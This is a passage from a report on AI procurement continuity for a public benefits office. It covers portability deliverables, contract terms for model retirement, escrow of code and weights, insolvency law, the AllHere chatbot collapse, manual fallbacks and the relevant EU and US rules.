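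An overall score can also hide failures in rare claims. If 2% of claimants are self-employed, a random sample of 2,200 contains only about 44 of them, too few to reliably detect even a fall from 95% to 80% within the group. The office should add more cases of the types where a mistake would do the most harm.

### What to require from the supplier

Morgan Lewis recommends "portability deliverables" for deals in which the customer cannot take the model itself. The office's list could look like this:

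| Deliverable | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Prompt library | Every prompt in the chain, with earlier versions and the reason for each change |
| Evaluation set | Test cases, agreed answers, grading rules, and past results for each model |
| Configuration | Thresholds, filters, search settings, model settings and tool permissions |
| Tuning material | The examples used for training, and the tuned weights where the licence allows |
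| Documentation | A map of the whole workflow, known errors and guidance for staff |

The supplier should deliver updated copies during the contract, in files that the office can open without the supplier's software. The only copy should not sit on a supplier's platform, because suppliers can close their tools, as OpenAI has decided to do with its prompt storage and testing tools.

Tuned weights are often unavailable for proprietary models, so the training examples may be the only part of the tuning that the office can reuse. If the supplier has tuned an open-weight model, it can hand over the weights too. The contract should require this, particularly if it follows GSA in making deletion the default.

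These deliverables matter more for complex systems. In Kim's data, developers added a median of six lines of code to move an application that used only prompts. The median was 63 lines for agents, 155 for systems that search a document collection, and 693 for applications with fine-tuned models. The benefits assistant searches rules and uses other software, so moving it will probably take more than changing a model name.

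The office could add these terms for model changes:

| Term | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| Notice | The Supplier shall check the developer's and host's retirement dates every working day, and shall tell the Office of any change within one working day. |
| Testing | The Supplier shall let the Office test any replacement model, in the Office's own configuration, for at least 30 days while the current model remains in service. |
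| Approval | The Supplier shall not put a replacement into service without the Office's written approval. If it fails the agreed tests, the Supplier shall correct the fault or offer another model at no extra charge. |
| Second model | The Supplier shall keep available a model from a different developer that has passed the agreed tests within the past six months. |
| Visible failure | If the model is unavailable, the system shall tell the caseworker and shall not produce a draft. |

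Daily checks take little work because OpenAI publishes shutdown dates in a machine-readable format. They are also safer than waiting for an email, which may go to the wrong person. Kim found developers who learned of a model's retirement only when their software returned an error.

The office needs the second model as well as the testing term because the integrator cannot keep a model in service after the developer or host withdraws it. Testing the second model every six months makes the contract more expensive, but it is the only one of these terms that provides a tested replacement when a host gives just 14 days' notice.

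### What open interfaces make portable

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that Anthropic released in 2024 for connecting AI applications to other software. A small program called an MCP server presents a set of tools, each with a name, a description and a list of inputs. Any compatible AI application can use them. The benefits office could have separate servers for case files, tax records and payments. If the office has the right to keep those servers, a new supplier can connect to them instead of rebuilding each integration.

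A new model may still misuse the tools it reaches through MCP. It selects tools based on their descriptions, so it may check tax records for the wrong year or skip the check. A server can supply prompt templates, but another model may respond to them differently. The office's thresholds and test cases need separate contract terms, and its security team still has to decide what the new supplier may access. The office also loses any tools built into the old supplier's own agent, like the ones Google renamed, unless it has its own version.

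Some developers also use a gateway, a layer of software that sends requests to different models through one interface. It can reduce the number of places where code names a particular model, but it does not make developers update their applications sooner. In Kim's data, 70% of changes to applications that already had a gateway came after the shutdown date, compared with 72% for those without one. Kim concludes that a gateway makes the fix smaller, but the raw median was 20 added lines with a gateway and eight without, perhaps because larger applications are more likely to have one.

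The office can check a bidder's claim of portability before it awards the contract. It can ask the bidder to connect a second model to the same MCP servers, load the same prompts and run the 140-case test.

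## Placing software and model weights in escrow

An integrator that has gone out of business cannot correct a faulty export or keep a second model ready. If it held the only working copy of the benefits assistant, the office may have rights to that copy but no one to get it from. With escrow, a third party already holds a copy and releases it to the buyer after a defined event, such as the supplier's insolvency.

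Iron Mountain, a storage company, dates the technology escrow industry to 1982, when most customers ran software on their own machines. If the supplier failed, the software kept running, and the customer needed the source code (the version programmers write and edit) only to fix faults and make changes. The benefits assistant runs on a cloud host's machines and uses a model whose developer keeps the weights. Escrow can protect the office if the integrator fails, but protects it much less if the host or the developer withdraws.

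### How an escrow agreement works

1. **Agreement.** The integrator, the office and an escrow agent sign a contract that lists the contents of the deposit, the release events and the fees. The office should make this a condition of the main contract, because the integrator has little reason to agree later.
2. **Deposit.** The integrator sends the agent its source code. Escode, an escrow company, advises including build instructions, any specially made tools, and details of the environment and configuration.
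3. **Updates.** The integrator deposits a new copy after each significant change. A two-year-old deposit might contain code written for a model that no longer exists.
4. **Verification.** The agent or an independent expert checks that the deposit works.
5. **Release.** The office tells the agent that a release event has occurred. The integrator has a fixed time to object, and if it doesn't, the agent hands over the deposit.
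6. **Use.** A licence sets out what the office may do with the material. EscrowTech's *Software Escrow Definition & Types Of Escrow* gives maintaining, modifying and enhancing the software as examples. The licence should also cover any new supplier the office appoints, since caseworkers cannot maintain the code themselves.

The office doesn't need escrow for material it already receives. If the integrator delivers prompts and test cases every six months, the office can keep them on its own systems. Escrow suits material the integrator won't share with customers while it is still in business, mainly its source code.

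Agents offer several levels of verification:

| Level | What the agent does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Opens the files, scans them for viruses and compares them with the agreed list | Code that doesn't work, or a necessary file that nobody listed |
| Build | Follows the instructions on a clean machine to turn the code into a program | Missing data, or outside services that the program needs |
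| Full run | Sets up the whole service and processes test claims | Faults that appear only at 2,000 claims a day |

The only figures on incomplete deposits come from an escrow vendor, Iron Mountain. Its *Escrow verification services FAQ* gives a rate of over 76% for deposits the company receives for analysis. A directory listing for the company gives 80–90% for all deposits, citing unnamed studies. Iron Mountain sells verification, and customers may be more likely to pay for it when they distrust a deposit, so the true rate could be much lower. Even so, the office should pay for a full run at the start and a build test after major changes. Otherwise, it may discover a missing file only when nobody is left to supply it.

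There is even less evidence on releases from escrow. In an interview, the escrow vendor Iron Mountain described a publishing company that obtained source code after its software developer ran out of money. The software accounted for a sizable share of the publisher's business, and the publisher wanted to keep maintaining and selling it. The vendor chose this example, and it doesn't show how often releases happen or succeed.

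Some deposits are incomplete because the supplier doesn't own everything in its product. EscrowTech's *The Purpose of Software Escrow (And How to Do It Right)* gives the example of a spell checker from another company. The supplier may not have the checker's source code, or may have to negotiate with the owner for the right to deposit it. In the benefits assistant, the largest component owned by another company is the model.

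The office also has to consider how long a release would take. Suppose the integrator has 10 working days to object, and a new supplier then needs 20 to get the service running. Even without an objection, the backlog would grow by 36,000 claims. A dispute lasting another 60 working days would add 72,000 more. The agreement should therefore name an expert who must decide any dispute within 10 working days, and it should let the office use the deposit in the meantime.

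### What insolvency law allows

When a supplier becomes insolvent, an administrator or trustee takes over and tries to raise money for its creditors. That person can often abandon contracts that would cost the company more than they earn. The office could then lose its licence to the software, even if the escrow agent still held a perfect copy.

American law gives customers some protection if a licensor goes bankrupt. In 1985, a federal appeals court held in *Lubrizol* that a company lost its right to use a metal-coating process when the bankrupt owner rejected the licence. Congress responded in 1988 by adding section 365(n) to the Bankruptcy Code. If a trustee rejects a licence of intellectual property, the customer can now either treat the contract as over and claim damages, or keep its rights as they stood just before the bankruptcy. A customer that keeps its rights must go on paying royalties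 and cannot deduct its losses from them. In return, the trustee must not interfere with any right the licence or a supplementary agreement gives the customer to get the material from someone else, such as an escrow agent.

The escrow agreement should state that it is supplementary to the licence. The licence to the deposited material should start at signature, because section 365(n) of the US Bankruptcy Code preserves existing rights and a trustee might dispute a licence that begins only on release. Making bankruptcy the only release event is also risky, since US law restricts clauses that change a contract solely because one side is bankrupt. A supplier's failure to provide support for five working days is a safer trigger and usually occurs earlier.

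Section 365(n) does not require the trustee to maintain software or keep a service running. It may not help at all if the office has bought only access to an online service, because the office has no licence to keep.

Germany has no equivalent law protecting software licence holders when a supplier becomes insolvent. Under section 103 of its Insolvency Code, the administrator can choose whether to perform a contract that neither side has fully performed. If the administrator refuses, the customer may be left with a claim for damages against a company that cannot pay. Proposals in 2007 and 2012 to protect licence holders did not become law. The courts have helped in some cases. In 2005, the Federal Court of Justice upheld a transfer of software rights that took effect only when the contract was terminated, because the parties had agreed to it before the insolvency. A German benefits office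 would still do better to pay for a permanent licence at the start and take delivery of the code during the contract, so that an administrator has few remaining obligations to refuse.

### Lessons from voting machines

Public bodies have long used escrow for election software. California's rules date from 1995 and at first covered only the code that counts ballots, according to the California Secretary of State. The state later added ballot-marking systems and the software that counties use to track voter registration.

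Under the California Secretary of State's *California Code of Regulations*, no county may use a voting system until the vendor has deposited its source code in an approved facility. The deposit must include complete build instructions and a list of compatible off-the-shelf products. The vendor must deposit every change before it is used in an election, and must certify to each affected county within five working days that the deposit is complete. Neither the vendor nor the escrow company may have a financial interest in the other.

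The state also found a way to make sure the deposit matches the approved software. An earlier text of the law, *California Statutes § 19212 Approved source codes*, required the copy to come directly from the federal election commission or the agency that had tested the system. The copy was due within 10 business days of approval, a deadline the 2025 version in Counsel Stack's *Elections Code* keeps. The benefits office could do the same by having whoever runs its acceptance tests send the tested version to the escrow agent.

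California's rules are weaker on continuity. The escrow company does not have to verify what it receives, although the Secretary of State can audit a deposit. One stated aim is to let a county keep using and maintaining its system if the vendor cannot support it. But if a county demands access, the vendor can send the escrow company a sworn statement that the condition for access has not occurred or no longer exists, and the company must then keep the deposit closed. A county with months until its next election might be able to wait for a court to decide, but the benefits office would fall 1,200 claims further behind every working day.

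Escrow requirements can also drive a supplier away. A 2005 North Carolina law required vendors to place in escrow all software relevant to how their voting systems worked. Diebold, then one of the largest makers of voting machines, objected that it could not supply code belonging to other companies, such as Microsoft's Windows, and withdrew from the state that December. The developer of a leading AI model would probably also withdraw if a benefits office demanded the model's weights.

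Ordinary government IT contracts also contain useful definitions. The Los Angeles Unified School District's contract with the supplier 2Sigma School defines "Code Documentation" as text that explains what the source code does, along with its data structure, algorithms and interfaces. A programmer new to the benefits assistant would need that explanation. GovLoop's *Continuity by Contract*, an opinion piece by the consultant Rhonda Farrell, observes that AI contracts frequently omit the escrow and exit terms often found in traditional IT contracts.

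### The collapse of AllHere

The same school district lost an AI supplier in 2024, a small Boston company called AllHere. The district had hired it to build Ed, a chatbot that would answer students' and parents' questions about grades, attendance and school services. The contract was worth up to $6 million over five years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAUSD shelves its hyped AI chatbot to help students* (2024). Later reports give $6.2 million.

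The district launched Ed on 20 March 2024. On 14 June, AllHere furloughed most of its staff, and the district switched the chatbot off the same day. It had paid $3 million by then. Officials said they had received no earlier warning. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that they considered the payments appropriate for the work done and ruled out any more.

The district kept the online portal that had hosted the chatbot, Ed, so families could still sign in once and find the same information through menus and links. The contract gave the district ownership of Ed and a 2% royalty if other districts used it (Keierleber (2024), in *L.A. schools probe charges its hyped, now-defunct AI chatbot misused student data*). But when AllHere filed for bankruptcy, it listed the chatbot's source code among its own assets, with a value of "unknown" (Keierleber (2024), in *Ed tech startup behind L.A. schools’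 failed $6M AI chatbot*).

A verified escrow deposit would have given the district a copy of the code, whatever the bankruptcy papers listed. It probably would not have kept Ed running, because AllHere also supplied the people who supervised the chatbot. LAist's *Communities demand transparency after Ed, LAUSD’s AI chatbot, fails* reports that the district removed Ed because those staff could no longer supervise it, and said Ed would return only with human oversight. Ed was also unfinished, as it answered only questions it recognised, and AllHere had been working with the district to expand its knowledge.

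If bankruptcy had been the only release event, the district would also have had to wait two or three months after Ed went offline. Keierleber dates the bankruptcy petition to mid-August, while later reports give September. Requiring AllHere to report its own financial trouble might not have helped either. Prosecutors later charged its founder with defrauding investors, which she denies, and a supplier that misleads its investors could mislead its customers too.

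The code for the chatbot Ed may have been of little use to a new supplier. A former AllHere engineering manager alleged that Ed put students' personal information into prompts that did not need it and sent seven out of eight requests to servers overseas. If the allegations are true, the supplier would have had to fix those faults before using the code from an escrow deposit.

As of March 2026, Keierleber and Moore could not establish what had happened to the Ed chatbot or its underlying software (*AllHere Set Meeting With LAUSD Leaders Months Before Landing $6.2M Chatbot Deal*, 2026). The superintendent who had championed it resigned that June, after the FBI searched his home and office. *Lessons Learned About Bold Tech Initiatives From the LAUSD Chief’s Departure* (Peetz Stephens, Prothero and Vilcarino, 2026) reports that he denied wrongdoing and had not been charged with any crime.

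Other districts lost their supplier too. Miami-Dade's schools had paid AllHere about $1.6 million for an earlier text-messaging tool, Government Technology reports. After AllHere abandoned the contract, the school system moved to bar it from new business for three years, but that was unlikely to deter a company that was closing down. AllHere had active contracts with 10 districts when it went bankrupt, and most used the messaging tool. Those districts could have shared the cost of one escrow deposit and one full-run test.

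### What an AI deposit must contain

A deposit of ordinary source code would leave out much of what the benefits assistant needs:

| Item | What happens without it | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The system produces no drafts | The developer; for an open-weight model, anyone with a copy |
| Inference code, which loads the weights and runs the model | The weights are unusable, or give different answers | The developer or host |
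| Safety filters | The system may reveal personal data or produce improper drafts | The developer and integrator |
| Retrieval index, with its source documents and embedding model | Drafts don't reflect the current benefit rules | The integrator |
| Hardware specification | The new supplier may rent machines that cannot run the model | The host |
| Operating instructions and staff contacts | Engineers have to work out the system by trial and error | The integrator |

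The hardware specification matters because large models need unusual machines. Each weight typically takes up two bytes, so a model with 400 billion weights fills 800 gigabytes. A server with eight AI chips, each with 141 gigabytes of memory, has 1,128 gigabytes, which leaves 328 for the claims it is processing. A server with four of these chips could not hold the model unless engineers compressed it, which might change its answers.

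Escrow does not cover the integrator's engineers, but the contract can make them easier for the office to hire after a release. Some of them will be looking for work if the integrator fails. The contract can require the integrator to keep an up-to-date list of the people who run the service, and to waive any terms that would stop them from working for the office after a release.

Even with a complete deposit, someone has to turn the files into a running service. For a hosted system, taking over the live environment is quicker. The escrow agent can hold administrator credentials for the cloud account, so that after a release the office controls the system that was already processing claims. This works only if the integrator keeps the office's system in a separate account, because otherwise the credentials would expose other customers' data.

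The office also needs the right to pay the host directly, because an integrator in financial trouble may stop paying its bills. It should have its own account with the model's developer, since the assistant will stop drafting if the integrator's account closes. If these arrangements let the office take over in two days, the backlog would grow by 2,400 claims instead of 36,000.

Farrell recommends choosing one AI system for a pilot and trying to load its data and models into a neutral repository. The benefits office should also run its 140-case test on the restored system, because a successful load shows only that the files are readable.

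### Why developers won't deposit their strongest models

Farrell suggests model escrow "where feasible", but it isn't feasible for most of the leading proprietary models. Their weights are among their developers' most valuable trade secrets, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer. A developer that agreed to escrow would be risking its weights for a small share of a contract worth $1.6 million a year.

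Theft is a particular concern because a developer cannot recall stolen weights, and every escrow agent that held a copy would give thieves another target. A thief could also remove the model's safeguards, as users of open-weight models can. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, puts the cost of doing this to a powerful Chinese open-weight model at a few thousand dollars in computing.

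The usual release events also fit these models badly. The office is more likely to lose a model because the developer retires it than because the developer goes bankrupt. If the agreement made retirement a release event, the developer would have to hand over a model roughly every year.

These reasons to refuse are good for the most capable models but weaker for small, specialised ones, such as a model that only reads scanned claim forms. A thief could do less harm with such a model, and the office could run it on an ordinary server. Its supplier may also be a start-up that depends on a few public contracts, which makes the supplier more likely to fail and gives it more reason to accept the office's terms. The office should concentrate its demands for weight escrow on these models.

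For a leading model, a large buyer could ask the developer, instead of placing the weights in escrow, to let the cloud host keep running the model for six months after the developer becomes insolvent or retires it. The weights would stay on machines where the developer already allows them. A single benefits office is unlikely to get this promise, but a national government or a group of offices might.

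### Building on an open-weight model

With an open-weight model, the office can download the weights before it signs anything. It doesn't need a release event, and no supplier can object. It should store the weights with their checksums, the inference code and the licence that applied on the day of the download. The download won't include the integrator's code, prompts and index, so the office will still need to get those separately.

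The licence needs checking. The House committee reports that some newer Chinese models require certain large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A copy the office already holds would keep working, but the office might not be able to get the next version on the same terms.

With open weights, the office can also change hosts without rewriting its prompts, because several companies can run the same model. It should still repeat its tests after a move, since one host may compress the weights more than another to save money.

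Paying a host to run the model can also be much cheaper than running it in-house. If a host charges 20 cents a claim, the office's 500,000 claims a year would cost $100,000. To run the model itself, the office might rent two eight-chip servers, one of them a spare, at $3 an hour for each chip. The servers would cost about $96,000 a year for 2,000 working hours, or $420,000 around the clock. Two engineers at $150,000 each would bring the total to between about $400,000 and $720,000. On these invented figures, the office should pay a host and keep its own copy of the weights in case every host drops the model.

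A weaker model could easily cost more than the office saves on hosting, since staff costs would rise by $0.4 million a year if each caseworker handled just five fewer claims a day. The best open-weight models are close to the leading proprietary ones, but most of them are Chinese. The House committee concluded that American companies choose them for their price, flexibility and near-frontier performance, and that the US has no competitive open-weight alternative. Companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash have used Chinese models for tasks including customer assistance and taking inventory (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The benefits office should test such models on its own claims, because general rankings don't measure how well they apply benefit rules.

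Public bodies face political limits on that choice. Jenner & Block pointed out that the ban on foreign AI in GSA's March draft also covered open-source components. An American integrator could have broken the rule by building on a Chinese model, even if it ran the model entirely on American servers. GSA dropped the ban in June.

The final clause's exception for fully open models does not cover open-weight models. But under the definition of "subcontractor" in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a developer that publishes weights and never sees government data may owe no duties. This is close to what ACT (2026), a technology trade group, had requested. The host that runs the model does handle government data, and the main contractor remains responsible for complying with the clause.

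Congress may go further. The House report recommends keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work. A separate bill would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The Republican chairs of the two House committees compare Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE equipment, which became so common in American phone networks that Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

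The comparison is imperfect, because replacing a model requires no physical work on phone masts. But the committee is right that companies can adapt and rename a model without disclosing its origin, and that replacing it can take months. An office could learn only after a ban that its "American" assistant runs on a Chinese model. The contract should require the integrator to name every model in the system, along with its developer, its licence and the model it derives from.

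An office that prefers a proprietary model for daily work can still use an open-weight one as its tested second model. Suppose its 40 caseworkers could each handle 40 claims a day with the second model. They would clear 1,600 claims a day, so the backlog would grow by 400 a day instead of 1,200 while the main model was unavailable.

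## Requiring a service that works without the AI

A tested second model protects the benefits office if its main model disappears, but not if the network fails or the host that runs both models goes down. The office also needs a way to keep paying claimants without AI. How much it should spend on this backup depends on how fast the work piles up and how long outages last.

### Why the backlog stays after the AI returns

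With the AI off, the office's backlog grows by 1,200 claims a day and reaches 12,000 after ten working days. Once the AI is back on, the caseworkers can again decide 2,000 claims a day, but 2,000 new claims also arrive each day, so the backlog stays at 12,000. If the office takes claims in order, everyone who applies from then on waits six working days longer.

The general rule is:

Backlog = (N − F) × D

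Days to clear it = backlog ÷ (A − N)

N is the number of new claims a day, F is the number the office can decide a day during the outage, D is the length of the outage in working days, and A is the number it can decide a day with the AI. For this office, A equals N, so it needs extra capacity to clear any backlog. The 40 caseworkers would clear the 12,000 claims if they all worked six Saturdays with the AI. At time and a half, or $600 a day each, that would cost $144,000.

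That is less than a tenth of the $1.6 million the office pays for the system each year. Claimants bear most of the harm, because they go without money while they wait. An office that counts only its own costs will therefore spend too little on a fallback.

Suppose 30% of claims are urgent, for example because the claimant faces eviction. Thirty caseworkers can decide all 600 urgent claims by hand, and the other ten can decide 200 of the remaining 1,400. But if the AI normally identifies the urgent claims, staff will have to do that too. At two minutes a claim, sorting takes 67 hours a day, or about nine caseworkers. The other 31 could decide 620 claims, barely enough to cover the urgent ones. A few questions on the claim form about rent arrears and savings would avoid most of the sorting.

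### How long real outages last

The best evidence comes from cyberattacks on hospitals. The hospitals lost their records and test systems rather than an AI assistant, so staff often could not see the files they needed. But the hospitals still had their doctors and nurses, whereas the benefits office has already cut the people it would need to work without the AI.

In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, disrupted about a third of hospital trusts in England. The UK's National Audit Office estimated in *Investigation: WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS* (2017) that more than 19,000 appointments were cancelled. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found that infected trusts admitted about 6% fewer patients a day that week than in normal weeks, and that deaths did not rise.

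American hospitals fared worse. In *Hacked to Pieces?*, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay (2023) matched ransomware attacks to records from Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people. Hospitals treated 17–25% fewer patients in the first week of an attack and recovered within about three weeks. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, deaths rose from roughly three in 100 to four in 100. Ransomware disables many systems at once, so an AI outage alone should do less damage.

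Some outages last for months. Criminals attacked Ireland's health service on 14 May 2021, and staff went back to pen and paper. The service had the decryption key within a week, but PwC's review, *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), shows that it took until 21 September to decrypt every server and restore nearly all its applications. At the benefits office, an outage of that length would cover about 90 working days and leave a backlog of 108,000 claims, which would take 54 Saturdays to clear.

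A public body can also lose a service when criminals attack its supplier. In June 2024, criminals attacked Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals. The two worst-affected trusts postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and 1,700 planned procedures. King's College Hospital later confirmed that a long wait for a blood test had contributed to a patient's death. The hospitals could not match blood types as quickly as usual, so they used more type O blood, which is safe for most patients, and the national blood service had to appeal for donors. Benefits offices that share a supplier could similarly strain a common reserve if they all tried to hire the same temporary caseworkers in the same week.

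Hackney Council in London is a closer match to the office because it pays housing benefit. After a cyberattack in October 2020, some of its services did not return to normal until 2022, according to the UK's data protection regulator.

These cases were serious enough to be investigated, whereas most outages of hosted AI last hours. The office can cover those with overtime, but its fallback should be able to run for at least a month.

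### Four kinds of fallback

A recovery-time target is the longest the service may be down before the fallback takes over. The contract also needs a volume target, because a supplier could meet the time target by restoring a single working screen within the hour. The capacities and costs below are invented.

| Fallback | Contract duty | Recovery-time target | Claims a day | Yearly cost | What it fails to cover |
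|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second supplier | Keep a separate system loaded with current files, and start it at the office's request | 1 working day | 1,800 | $0.3m | Network failure; a fault at a shared host; a government order that covers both suppliers |
| Local model | Install a model on the office's machines and keep its rules and software current | 4 hours | 1,600 | $0.4m–$0.7m | Power cuts; an attack on the office's machines; a ban on the model |
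| Rule-based software | Deliver a program that calculates payments, and update it before benefit rules change | 1 hour | 1,200 | $0.1m | Scanned letters; unusual claims; anything that needs judgement |
| Manual work | Let staff open files and record decisions with every AI function off | 1 hour for urgent claims | 800 | $0.12m | Most of the volume |

A second supplier gives the office the most capacity, but it may depend on the same companies as the first. If both suppliers run Claude on AWS, for example, a single fault in Claude or AWS could stop both. Before paying for a second supplier, the office should ask each one to name its model developer and cloud host.

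A local model can keep drafting when the office has no outside connection if everything it needs is on site, including the index of benefit rules. Some software contacts its maker to check the customer's licence and stops if it gets no answer. The office can find such hidden dependencies by unplugging the network cable during the acceptance test and processing 100 claims. Without a connection, the model still cannot check income against tax records held elsewhere or send a payment. Staff would have to hold payments until the connection returned, and either hold the income checks too or use a recent copy of the records.

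Rule-based software follows instructions that people have written, such as "if weekly income is below this amount, pay this rate". It cannot read a tenancy agreement, but a caseworker who types in the figures gets the right payment and a finished letter. In the example, using the software raises output from 20 claims a day to 30. In the US, an order to stop using AI would leave it running, because federal policy does not count software that only follows human-written rules as AI.

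Manual work needs the least from any supplier. Its cost in the table pays for practice, not for replacing the 60 missing caseworkers.

Suppose the office expects one ten-day outage every two years. Rule-based software would cut the backlog from 12,000 claims to 8,000 and cost $0.2 million over the two years, or $50 for each claim it kept out of the backlog. Adding a second supplier would cut the backlog from 8,000 to 2,000 for another $0.6 million, or $100 a claim. On these figures, the office should start with manual work and rule-based software. A second supplier makes sense if the office expects longer outages, or if its claimants have no savings to live on while they wait.

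### Services cut off for political reasons

A government can bar every supplier in its country from serving a customer. The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, which tries war crimes, has faced this risk since February 2025, when President Trump sanctioned its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. That May, the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider, as *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC* recounts.

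Microsoft disputes part of this story. Its president, Brad Smith, told journalists that the company had neither ended nor suspended its services to the court. But heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* reports that a spokesperson also mentioned "the process that led to excluding the sanctioned official from Microsoft services". Both statements can be true, since the court could have kept its service while one official lost an account. Smith would not discuss how the account was shut off, and the court declined to comment, so it remains unclear who disabled it.

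Microsoft's lawyers reportedly concluded afterwards that the company only provides a platform, and that customers must decide which of their employees may use it. That position would help a public body if a government sanctioned one of its officials, but would give little protection if the sanctions covered the whole organisation.

The US imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court (ICC) on 9 October 2026. The order blocks the court's property in the United States or in the hands of US persons, subject to licences (OFAC's *International Criminal Court Designation and General Licenses* (2026)). One licence, listed in Mr. Sanctions' *October 9, 2026* (2026), permits certain transactions in telecommunications and business software. Anderson's *US sanctions against the ICC* (2026) describes the measures as a six-month ultimatum.

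After the first sanctions, the International Criminal Court backed up evidence in case Microsoft had to stop working with it. In October 2025 it confirmed that it would replace Microsoft Office with openDesk, an open-source package from a German state-owned company. Three staff members told the Associated Press that the court had moved off Microsoft products earlier in 2026 (Quell, 2026, *The Netherlands is bracing for potentially devastating US sanctions against the ICC*). Even so, shortly before the sanctions on the whole court, Dutch and court officials were hoping for a six-month grace period to cut the court's remaining ties to American companies.

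Those ties went beyond email. In 2022, the court signed a five-year, $2.5 million contract with Relativity, a Chicago company whose cloud software stores and analyses evidence. Its prosecutors also used AI to sort information that witnesses and governments submitted, and a new word processor would not replace either the evidence software or the AI.

No contract can make an American company defy such an order, because violations carry up to 20 years in prison or a $1 million fine. To be safe, companies may also cut off more than the law requires. Dutch ministers have been talking to the court's providers to prevent this. A contract can help by requiring the supplier to keep providing every part of the service that remains legal and to apply for any licence it needs.

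Few benefits offices face sanctions, but an office can prepare for them with little work by listing which government could stop each company in its supply chain from serving it. If the integrator, developer and host are all American, adding a second American supplier gives no protection against US sanctions. A model already installed on the office's machines would keep running, but an American manufacturer could no longer repair those machines.

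### Whether staff can still do the work

The figure of 800 claims a day assumes that caseworkers can still decide 20 claims each without the AI. The main reason to doubt this assumption is the Polish colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025.

Across 1,443 examinations without AI, the detection rate for precancerous growths fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) after doctors had been exposed to AI. The odds of finding a growth were 31% lower after adjustment for factors such as the patient's age and sex (HMP Global Learning Network). Rogelberg (2025) reports that Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, called the result a surprise and suspected overreliance on the AI. The season could also account for part of the fall, as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out.

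The Norwegian trial by Pedersen and colleagues, which found no significant loss, is stronger evidence because the researchers planned it in advance. But its 5,013 examinations were too few to rule out a loss. For experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of two or three. The AI had not helped these doctors find more polyps, so they may have had little reason to rely on it. Less experienced doctors found polyps in 39.5% of examinations with the AI, compared with 31.9% without it. After statistical adjustment, none of that gain remained when the researchers took the AI away.

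If caseworkers' speed fell in proportion to the Polish detection rate, the confidence interval would put the office's manual capacity between about 500 and 755 claims a day. At the lower end, the office could not decide all 600 of its urgent claims. Deciding claims is very different from examining a bowel, so this range shows only how much depends on caseworkers' manual speed, which the office has not measured.

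Neither study covers people who learned the job with AI from the start. Every doctor in the Norwegian trial had performed at least 100 examinations beforehand. If 15% of the office's caseworkers leave each year, then after five years more than half the staff will have joined since the AI was introduced. Some of them may never have decided a claim alone, and a refresher course would not be enough for people who were never trained to do so.

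### What the law already requires

The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of benefits systems, but not a working fallback. A July 2026 amendment, marked up in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the main duties for this kind of high-risk system to 2 December 2027. Under the amended text on EUR-Lex, a system already in service on that date is covered only if its design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

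Article 14 of the Act requires the provider to design the system so that people can monitor it, ignore its output and stop it. Under Article 26, the public body must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. To oversee the system, a caseworker needs to be able to decide a claim without it as well as reject its draft.

The wording on backups is weaker. High-risk systems must be as resilient as possible, but the European Commission's *Article 15* shows that backup or fail-safe plans are only one way to achieve this. Recital 75, reproduced by the German consultancy DATUREX, explains the rule and describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation. A benefits assistant that showed an error message and stopped drafting might meet that description even as 1,200 claims a day accumulated.

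The Act's AI literacy duty already requires employers to take measures to help staff understand the AI systems they use, though since July employers have not had to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. The duty does not require employers to prepare staff to do the job without AI.

US federal agencies must be ready to switch off "high-impact" AI, because Memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), requires them to "safely discontinue" any use that does not comply with its minimum practices. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. The memorandum presumes that AI used to decide claims for critical federal benefits is high-impact, even if a person approves each decision. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the minimum practices,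 which include testing, monitoring, operator training and human review of appeals.

Like the EU rules, the memo gives little detail on how the service should continue without the AI. It requires a fail-safe only where practicable, and the operator training is about interpreting the AI's output. But an agency must assess the effects of both using and not using the AI, and that assessment is a natural place to record the agency's manual capacity.

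The memo also lets an agency's chief AI officer waive a minimum practice if meeting it would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". An agency that cannot work without its AI has a stronger case for such a waiver than one with a good fallback, so lock-in could keep a non-compliant system running. The officer must recertify each waiver every year, report it to the White House budget office within 30 days and publish a summary, which lets outsiders see when an agency relies on this argument. A fallback that can handle the full volume of urgent claims would make the argument much harder to defend.

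### Dividing the work between supplier and buyer

The supplier controls the software, so the contract can make it responsible for everything staff need from that software during an outage:

| Subject | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| Work without AI | The Supplier shall ensure that a caseworker can open a claim, record a decision and send it for payment while every AI function is off. |
| Offline copy | The Supplier shall give the Office, every working day, a copy of all open claims that staff can read without a network connection. The copy shall show which claims are urgent. |
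| Recovery | If the AI is unavailable for more than one hour, the Supplier shall start the agreed fallback within the target time and at the agreed daily volume. |
| Shared dependencies | The Supplier shall list every company and data centre on which both the main system and the fallback depend, and shall update the list within five working days of any change. |
| Government orders | If an order restricts the service, the Supplier shall tell the Office within one working day, continue every part of the service that remains lawful, apply for any available licence, and export the Office's data while it may still do so. |

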